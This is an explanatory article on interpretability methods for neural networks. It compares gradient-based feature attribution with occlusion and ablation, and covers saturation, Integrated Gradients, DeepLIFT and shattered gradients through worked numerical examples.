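# When gradient explanations of neural networks mislead and perturbation is more faithful

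## Two ways to measure what a model depends on

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces a score for each class it has learned, such as "goldfish" or "albatross". A language model takes in text and produces a score for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights, which are the multipliers in this arithmetic, but reading millions of weights does not show a person why the classifier labeled one photograph an albatross. Researchers therefore use feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much the output depends on it.

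Most of these scores are measured in one of two ways. Gradient explanations compute them from the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Perturbation explanations change or remove a feature and record how the output changes. The two methods often rank the features of the same input differently.

### The gradient

A model maps features x₁, x₂, … to an output score f(x). The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ alone changes by a vanishingly small amount. If it equals 5, raising xᵢ by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.005. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives, one per feature.

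Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient on image classifiers by starting from a linear model, where the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score. For each pixel, they took the absolute values of the derivatives for the three colour channels, kept the largest, and displayed the results as a picture called a saliency map. They expected the bright spots to fall on the object.

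The main attraction of the gradient is that it takes little computation. The software first runs the network forwards and keeps the intermediate values. It then uses the chain rule to work back from the output one layer at a time, multiplying the result so far by the slope of each layer's operation and adding the results where several routes meet. Suppose a toy network has one hidden unit, h = x₁ + 2x₂, and output f = h². At x₁ = x₂ = 1, h is 3 and f is 9. The slope of h² at that point is 6, and multiplying 6 by the two input weights gives ∂f/∂x₁ = 6 and ∂f/∂x₂ = 12. The software computes the 6 once and uses it for both inputs, and it would do the same for many thousands of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and one backward pass gives a derivative for every one of them and for every activation (the output of an internal unit).

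A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that gradient times input was originally proposed to sharpen attribution maps. A better reason to use it is that a gradient is an effect per unit, so multiplying it by the number of units present estimates what the feature contributes. Gradient times input also keeps its sign, while a saliency map drops it and so can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

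### Occlusion and ablation

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier responds to the object in a picture or to its surroundings by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden but the ball was visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel, which shows that strong activity inside a network does not prove that the output depends on that activity.

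This method is occlusion, and its score for feature i is a plain subtraction:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by b)

The replacement value b is called the baseline. The usual choices are zero, mid-grey, an average over the data or a blurred copy of the image. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, repeat two warnings from earlier work, that zero is a poor substitute for a missing blood sugar reading and that, with a solid-colour baseline, pixels that already have that colour cannot receive any credit.

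Occlusion needs a separate model run for every feature it tests. For the 224 by 224 photograph, that means 50,176 runs, one per pixel. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) describes the exhaustive version as typically infeasible for larger images, and practitioners generally blank out a coarse grid of patches instead. Patch size then affects the result. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, the map focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) instead covered random combinations of regions and scored each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Saliency Strikes Back* that methods of this sort typically need thousands of runs for one explanation.

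Ablation applies the same subtraction inside the network. The experimenter picks an internal component, such as a neuron or a layer, replaces its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and then runs the rest of the network. The component's score is the resulting change in the output. Researchers call it activation patching when the new value comes from another input. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the same result from a gradient.

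### Three levels of access

The measurements a person can take depend on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box (send queries and read outputs), grey-box (some view of the internals, such as hidden activations) and white-box (full access, including gradients). For choosing an explanation method, it helps to classify access by what a person can do.

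Query access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough for occlusion and for the random masks of Petsiuk and colleagues. It also allows a rough estimate of a slope, obtained by changing one feature slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the feature. But this takes one query per feature, so it loses the efficiency that made gradients attractive.

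Intervention access adds the ability to overwrite internal activations and rerun the model. Ablation needs this ability, since reading the activations is not enough, but it needs nothing more. It takes two forward runs and a subtraction, with no derivatives, although people often group it with gradients because both deal with the inside of the network. A company could in principle offer intervention access through an interface that accepts edits to activations and returns outputs, while keeping the weights on its own servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) similarly notes that an evaluator can carry out causal mediation analysis layer by layer without full access to the model. This technique measures how interventions on activations change outputs.

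Gradient access is the ability to compute derivatives of the output with respect to inputs and internal activations. In practice, it usually comes with having the weights.

### Where the two measurements agree

A simple identity connects occlusion to the gradient. Start with feature i at its baseline b and slide it up to its real value xᵢ, holding everything else still. Each small step changes the output by the local slope times the length of the step. Adding up the steps gives the whole change:

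f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = b) = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dt, from t = b to t = xᵢ

The right-hand side equals (xᵢ − b) times the average slope between b and xᵢ. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to one feature at a time, and Ancona and colleagues write it out for a baseline of zero. It holds for most modern networks, whose outputs have kinks but no jumps. With a zero baseline, occlusion multiplies the feature's value by the average slope, while gradient times input multiplies it by the slope at xᵢ. They are equal if the slope is constant.

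Ancona and colleagues illustrate the linear case with two investments that produce a total capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, C is $115,000. Removing x₁ lowers C by $105,000 and removing x₂ lowers it by $10,000, the same values that gradient times input gives.

Now consider a curved function, f = x₁² + 3x₂, at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 6, where the output is 16 + 18 = 34. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 16. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 4 × 8 = 32, which is twice as large, because it uses the slope at the input. That slope, 2x₁, is 8 at x₁ = 4 but averages only 4 as x₁ goes from 0 to 4.

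| Model | Feature | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Occlusion, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ | x₁ | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ | x₂ | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| x₁² + 3x₂ | x₁ | 4 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| x₁² + 3x₂ | x₂ | 6 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

In the curved model, gradient times input ranks x₁ first, but removal shows that x₂ matters slightly more. Gradient times input can also understate a feature's effect. In the extreme case, called saturation, the slope at the input is close to zero even though removing the feature would change the output greatly.

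Real networks are occasionally close to linear. Ancona and colleagues studied five methods, including gradient times input and occlusion. They proved that these methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that all five then give the same scores. They found that a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative came close to this case. Each word affected the classification more or less independently of its neighbours, and all the methods gave equivalent scores.

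Gradient methods also depend on a baseline when they average gradients along a path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) applies integrated gradients to f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). This method moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slopes along the way. From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives an attribution of 1/2. From (1, 0), x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1, because only x₂ has moved. Both results are correct, since each compares the input with a different baseline.

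### Two questions, and what counts as faithful

In the investment example, the plain gradient ranks x₂ far above x₁ (10 against 1.05), while occlusion ranks x₁ far above x₂ ($105,000 against $10,000). They disagree even though the model is linear and both calculations are correct. The gradient is useful for an investor deciding where to put the next dollar, while the contributions show where the $115,000 came from. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one, and they say local attribution is the right kind for finding the smallest change to an input that will change the model's answer.

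Asking how the output responds to a tiny change in an input is different from asking what happens if that input is removed. A correctly computed gradient always answers the first question correctly, but it is easy to misread as an answer to the second. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) correctly describes a high-gradient pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction, but it adds that the network is "looking at" that pixel, which is a claim about dependence. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of gradient methods, also defines an important feature by the effect of removing it. Calling a gradient misleading means judging it by how well it reflects that effect.

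This standard is called faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of the reasons language models give for their own answers, applies a practical version of this standard, in which an explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter. It specifies a family of interventions, such as masking a word or altering an internal variable, and counts an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance. It also requires that training prepared the model for the altered states, since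 the model's response to an input unlike anything in training may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

How faithful an explanation is depends a good deal on which family of interventions is used to test it. One measure that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, infidelity, takes the gap between the change an explanation predicts and the change that occurs, squares it and averages over many perturbations. In the curved model, the gradient predicts that lowering x₁ from 4 to 3.99 will reduce the output by 0.08, and the actual reduction is 0.0799. For lowering x₁ from 4 to 0, it predicts a reduction of 32 but the actual reduction is 16, so the gradient is unfaithful for removals even though it is faithful for small changes.

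Two widely used tests, both from Petsiuk and colleagues, favor removal. For the deletion score, the tester removes features in the order an explanation ranks them, starting with the most important, and plots the output as it falls. A good ranking makes the output drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In the curved model, occlusion ranks x₂ first, and removing features in that order takes the output from 34 to 16 to 0. Gradient times input ranks x₁ first, which takes the output from 34 to 18 to 0. The areas are 16.5 for occlusion and 17.5 for gradient times input when the horizontal axis is the fraction of features removed. For the insertion score, the tester adds features to a blank input in the same order, and a larger area is better. Occlusion's order gives 17.5 and that of gradient times input gives 16.5.

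For a photograph, the vertical axis is usually the probability of the predicted class. Hama and colleagues replaced pixels with black and report a deletion score of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross. They interpret this to mean that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely fails to recognise the bird. Petsiuk and colleagues also used a constant value for deletion, but for insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can label an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. Such artefacts are one source of bias in these scores.

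Occlusion does not perform best on every such test, even though the test also works by removing inputs. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels one by one from a handwritten zero, first in the order given by single-pixel occlusion and then in the order given by integrated gradients. Deleting occlusion's top pixels had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. They attribute this to single-pixel occlusion testing each pixel with all the others still in place, so that when several pixels carry the same evidence, removing any one of them changes little.

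## Saturation: a flat slope under a feature that matters

The model f(x) = min(1, x) has one feature. Its output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. But setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both gradient scores are false negatives, because they mark x as unimportant even though the output depends entirely on it.

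*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. ReLUs are standard in image classifiers, so a real network can easily contain this function. The paper proposes a minimum requirement called sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails sensitivity at x = 2. Occlusion with the same baseline always meets it, because its score is the difference between the two outputs.

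The error can be almost as bad when a curve levels off without becoming completely flat. The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises steeply from 0 and levels off just below 1. Its slope is 5 × exp(−5x), which is 5 at x = 0 but only about 0.034 at x = 1. At x = 1, gradient times input therefore gives x a score of about 0.034, while setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, about 29 times as much.

### Where flat regions arise

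Many flat regions come from the last step of a classifier. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to any feature equals the slope of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same factor for many classes, along with further terms for the other logits.

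Flat regions also arise deeper in the network. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, use sigmoids as gates that let a signal through or block it. If a word pushes a gate's input to 6, the gate is 99.75 per cent open and its slope is about 0.0025, so the gradient through the gate is close to zero even though removing the word might close it. A ReLU with a negative input has a slope of exactly zero, and the softmax that produces a language model's attention weights can saturate too.

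Explaining the logit instead of the probability, as is often advised, removes the p(1 − p) factor from the gradient. In a two-class model, that factor is the same for every feature of a given input, so removing it changes the size of the gradient scores but not their order. It helps when comparing different inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example with a logit x₁ + x₂ followed by a sigmoid, and a baseline of zero for both features. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ receives the whole 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, the probability rises by the same amount, but the two features share it and receive 0.25 each. The score of x₁ has halved even though its value has doubled. On the logit, its score doubles with its value, from 50 to 100.

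A feature that raises the logits of all classes equally has no effect on the probabilities, but it still receives a score when the logit is the output being explained. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a feature's average contribution across all classes.

Using the logit does not help either when the flatness begins earlier in the network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for saturation in GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They raised the brightness of each of thirty random photographs from zero to its real level and recorded the probability of the top class. The probability flattened for every photograph, even where its final value was well below 1, and for most photographs it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened as well.

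They also show that saturation can lead a saliency map to highlight pixels the classification does not need. GoogleNet classified one photograph as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is only one photograph, and blacking out regions has its own problems, but the probability would probably have dropped if those pixels had mattered.

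### The sweep test

You can check a feature for saturation by moving it from its real value to a baseline in perhaps twenty steps, holding everything else fixed, and plotting the output and the gradient at each step. You then compare the change that the gradient predicts, which is the slope at the real value times the distance to the baseline, with the actual change in the output. For 1 − exp(−5x), a coarse sweep from x = 1 to x = 0 looks like this.

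| x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.092 |
| 0.6 | 0.950 | 0.249 |
| 0.4 | 0.865 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.000 |

The predicted change of 0.034 is far smaller than the measured change of 0.993, which points to saturation. When the predicted change is far larger instead, the curve is steeper at the input than on the way there, as with the x₁² term earlier. The plot also shows where the output changes. In this sweep, lowering x from 1 to 0.4 reduces the output by only 0.13, and most of the drop comes after that.

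Someone with only query access can run the same sweep and estimate the slopes from the differences between neighbouring outputs. Measuring the effect of removing one feature takes only two outputs. A flat line all the way to the baseline doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant, since another feature may carry the same evidence, so it also helps to scale all the features together, as Sundararajan and colleagues did with brightness. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradient along such a path before trusting a summary of it.

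### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for saturation is Integrated Gradients, the method mentioned earlier that averages slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With b for the baseline and α for the fraction of the way from b to x, the score of feature i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

Software cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a deep network, so it takes m equally spaced points and averages the gradients there:

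IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

If the integral is exact, the feature scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. If the scores do not add up to the measured difference in output, the calculation used too few steps.

For min(1, x) at x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, exactly the effect of removal. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the true difference is 0.993, and the result depends on the number and placement of points in the sum. The formula above uses the slope at the end of each step, and the table also gives the result using the slope at the middle.

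| Steps | Score, slope at end of step | Shortfall | Score, slope at middle of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 97% | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 42% | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 23% | 0.983 |
| 20 | 0.874 | 12% | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.969 | 2.5% | 0.993 |
| 300 | 0.985 | 0.8% | 0.993 |

With one step, the formula reduces to gradient times input. With more steps, it approaches the right answer from below, because the slope falls along the path and the formula uses the slope at the end of each step, where it is lowest. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a general bound of L × d² / 2m on the error of this version of the sum, where m is the number of steps, d is the distance covered, and L is the fastest rate at which the slope changes. Here L is 25 and d is 1, so the bound is 12.5/m. The actual error is about a fifth of that, and it also roughly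 halves when the number of steps doubles.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the completeness check equals the numerical error of the integral taken over all features together. A small gap therefore shows that this integral was computed accurately, but it doesn't validate the choice of baseline or path, since every baseline and every smooth path satisfies completeness exactly.

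Errors in individual scores can also cancel. For example, f = exp(−5x₂) − exp(−5x₁) is 0 at both ends of the path from a baseline of zero to x₁ = x₂ = 1. Ten steps give x₁ a score of 0.766 and x₂ a score of −0.766. These add up to the correct total of 0, so the check passes even though both scores are 23 per cent too small in magnitude. A safer check is to rerun the calculation with twice as many steps and see whether the individual scores change.

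### What it costs

Each step of Integrated Gradients needs a gradient, which takes a forward run and a backward pass. This is inefficient for a single feature. In the example, 300 gradients give 0.985, while one occlusion query, together with the original output, gives the exact value, 0.993. But Integrated Gradients uses the same gradients for every feature, so 300 gradients score every pixel in the 224 by 224 photograph, while single-pixel occlusion needs 50,176 runs.

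The number of steps needed varies widely between models. Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to routes through an image classifier and reports a completeness error below 1 per cent of the output difference with as few as 8 steps.

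Language models have needed many more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. One calculation with *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a language model's uncertainty, averaged over 128 baselines and used 73,216 gradient evaluations. Prompts have far fewer words than photographs have pixels. Deleting each word of a 200-word prompt in turn takes fewer runs than Integrated Gradients with 500 steps, and none of those runs needs a backward pass.

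### Baselines, paths and wasted steps

Moving the baseline can change a score as much as saturation does. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 0.993, but a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.075 because most of the output's rise occurs before x = 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a near-zero output and also contains no signal, such as a black image. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope could also score zero for "elephant", but its features would contaminate the explanation.

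For text, they recommend setting all the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) to zero. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* rejects zero and padding embeddings as baselines because the model never learned to treat them as missing information. Its model was trained on text with masked words, so it has a mask symbol that it learned to treat that way. Ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next word, have no such baseline.

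The points between the baseline and the input can be unrealistic even if both ends are realistic. For example, a word embedding scaled by half does not correspond to a word. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank credit-loss forecasts, points out that two runs may contain different loans or use different model code, so interpolating between them can create invalid states. Gradients at such points count in the average, even though they describe the model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

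Integrated Gradients also passes through saturated regions and includes their slopes in its sum. Miglani and colleagues measured this effect in three older image classifiers, using 2,500 photographs and 200 steps from a zero baseline. They split each path at the point where the output had completed 90 per cent of its rise. In Inception-v3 this point came on average 28 per cent of the way along, so most of the steps fell in the nearly flat remainder.

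The scores from that flat remainder add up to only 10 per cent of the output change, but large positive and negative scores can cancel in that sum. In absolute value, the flat part contributed about 2.5 times as much as the steep part in Inception-v3 and about 1.8 times as much in ResNet-50 and VGG-19. When Miglani and colleagues kept only the steep part, the maps became less noisy and did better on a removal test that compares deleting the highest-ranked pixels with deleting the lowest-ranked ones. The score for Inception-v3 rose from 0.249 to 0.284, and the other two networks improved by a similar proportion. The gain is modest, and the test replaced pixels with zero, the same baseline the explanations used.

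Later methods change the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes quickly. *IG2* (2024) builds both the baseline and the path from the model's gradients to avoid flat areas. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces the broad structure of an image before the fine detail, because the straight path introduces everything at once and often collects noisy gradients. All three methods still depend on a choice of path.

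### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also compares the input with a baseline, but it does not follow a path. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. On the way back from the output, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with a ratio:

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

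The multipliers combine from layer to layer as slopes do in the chain rule. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the value inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is 0.5, even though its slope at the input is zero. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x's attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the effect of removing x. Computing the multipliers takes one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds.

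This simple version, called the Rescale rule, fails on a different kind of function. One example is f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. The Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the straight path from the baseline. Using more steps would not change this, since the slope for x₂ is zero everywhere on the path.

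Shrikumar and colleagues regard this result as misleading and propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately and gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. It is less subjective if features are judged by the effect of removing them, since x₂ is as necessary as x₁ and a score of zero is therefore a false negative. But no method that satisfies completeness can match occlusion here, because the two removal effects add up to 2 and the output changes by only 1.

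RevealCancel also did better in experiments. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA, partly to detect whether two short patterns were both present, a case much like the minimum. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. In a second test, the researchers erased up to 20 per cent of the pixels in handwritten digits to turn one digit into another, and RevealCancel was again the best at choosing which pixels to erase. Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient times input here, which the researchers take as a sign that saturation is uncommon in that network. This is a good reason to run the sweep before computing the integral.

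DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network carries out a calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input and showed that DeepLIFT assigns them different scores. Integrated Gradients always assigns such networks the same scores because it uses only the derivatives of the whole function. The difference matters less when inputs are close to the baseline, since Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule converges to Integrated Gradients for small changes.

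### Whether path methods now match perturbation

Recent comparisons suggest that path methods predict the effects of removal better than chance, but not accurately enough to replace measuring them. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small module that edits a language model's internal activations so that the model responds as if a suggestion had been added to or removed from the prompt. They scored the edit at each token with Integrated Gradients, then set selected edits to zero and reran the later layers.

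The median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the edits by size gave 0.36 and 0.53. However, each correlation covers only ten edits, and five of those were the highest-scoring in the response, which probably makes the agreement look better than it would over all tokens. The 16 steps used are also few for a language model, so numerical error may explain some of the disagreement.

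Gradient and perturbation methods can agree more closely in small models. *Noise-Robust Quantum State Characterization for Remote State Preparation with Deep Learning* (2026) finds that Integrated Gradients correlates strongly with input perturbation on 346 test samples, but notes that interactions and redundancy can still make their results differ. *WOMBAT* (2026), by contrast, includes molecular examples on which Integrated Gradients fails.

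The newer variants have not clearly changed this. Kim and Lee report better scores, but only in comparison with earlier path methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) plots three fidelity scores, including deletion, for several variants on six image architectures, and the middle halves of the distributions overlap substantially. These scores depend only on how a method ranks the pixels, so variants whose maps differ a lot in size and noise can score about the same. Some of the progress has come from outside path methods. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 word-removal comparisons using a single backward pass. It takes the derivative of a quantity that reflects the model's whole distribution over next words, instead of the score of one word.

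*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares explanation methods on images. On one perturbation score, where lower is better, the plain gradient got 5.91 and Integrated Gradients, with 50 or 100 steps from a black baseline, got 5.82 or 5.83. Their uncertainty ranges overlap. Averaging the plain gradient over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image lowered the score much more, to between 5.17 and 5.19, which suggests that noise in the gradients was a bigger problem for these images than saturation.

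## Shattered and noisy gradients

A gradient can also mislead when the output is bumpy on a small scale. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a ripple. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, so raising x by 1 raises the output by between 0.98 and 1.02. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 as x moves by about 0.003.

| x | Output | Slope | Gradient times input |
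|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.008 | 6.62 | 6.62 |
| 1.001 | 1.010 | −2.92 | −2.92 |
| 1.002 | 1.004 | −8.86 | −8.88 |

The output at x = 0 is 0, so the second column also gives the effect of setting x to zero. That effect stays close to 1 in all three rows, while gradient times input changes sign and size.

A ripple of height A and frequency ω adds at most A to the output but up to Aω to the slope. Dividing A by ten and multiplying ω by ten leaves the swings in the slope as large as before, so a ripple too small to matter over any sizeable change in the input can still dominate the gradient. Someone with only query access can avoid the problem by measuring the slope over a longer step. With a step of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.2 of the true trend.

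### Why depth shatters gradients

A network built from ReLUs computes a piecewise linear function. The slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects gradients because they wanted to know why very deep networks train better with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Networks with these connections are called residual networks, or resnets.

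They began with randomly weighted networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope at x is the sum of the weights of all units that have switched on by that point. Moving x slightly to the right switches on a few more units, so neighbouring slopes share most of their terms and the plot looks like a random walk. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before it, although neighbouring inputs were only about 0.016 apart. The plot for a 50-layer resnet fell between these two.

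A path runs from the input to the output through one unit in each layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The gradient is the sum of the weights of the active paths, meaning those on which every unit is on. In a random network, the weights of different paths are uncorrelated and average zero, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths active for both.

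Balduzzi and colleagues assume that units activate at random, so that in each layer half are on for any one input and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. After L layers, (1/2)^L of the paths are active for one input and (1/4)^L for both. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the correlation between the two inputs' gradients, 1/2^L.

In a resnet, a path can also skip a layer, and the skip is open for every input. With standard random weights, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2, with the skip and the route through the layer contributing 1 each. It multiplies the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by only 3/2, because the skip still contributes 1 but the route through the layer contributes 1/2. The correlation after L layers is therefore (3/4)^L.

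| Layers | Plain network, (1/2)^L | Resnet without batch normalization, (3/4)^L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 |
| 50 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000006 |

The correlation decays far more slowly when a resnet also uses batch normalization and multiplies each layer's contribution by a small factor β. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread. With both changes, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a related design, the highway network, the right settings keep the correlation near 0.61 at any depth, but each layer then changes its input very little.

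Batch normalization has the opposite effect in plain networks. Without it, most units in the fiftieth layer are either on for every input or off for every input, so the layer behaves almost linearly and the overlap between inputs is much larger than a quarter. Adding batch normalization makes units active about half the time, so the assumption holds on average. The 1/2^L formula therefore probably overstates shattering in plain networks without normalization.

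### What happens after training

All of this theory describes networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and leave its effect on training as an open problem. They showed that very deep plain networks learn better if their starting weights make them compute a linear function, which has no shattering. Networks of nearly 200 layers that started this way did about as well as resnets on a set of small photographs. This supports their account of why deep networks are hard to train, but people usually want explanations of networks that have already been trained.

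Measurements on trained networks are mixed. Muzellec and colleagues found similar amounts of fine-grained noise in the gradients of trained and untrained copies of ResNet50, a common 50-layer image classifier. In VGG16, an older classifier without skip connections, the untrained copy's gradients were only slightly noisier.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained smaller image networks and varied their design. Depth made little difference to the noise, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalization increased the noise considerably. The researchers point out that the skip-connection result is hard to reconcile with the earlier theory.

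These experiments measure how much a gradient varies between neighbouring pixels of one image, but the theory concerns how the gradient varies between inputs. A network could have a grainy gradient map that stays the same for every similar photograph.

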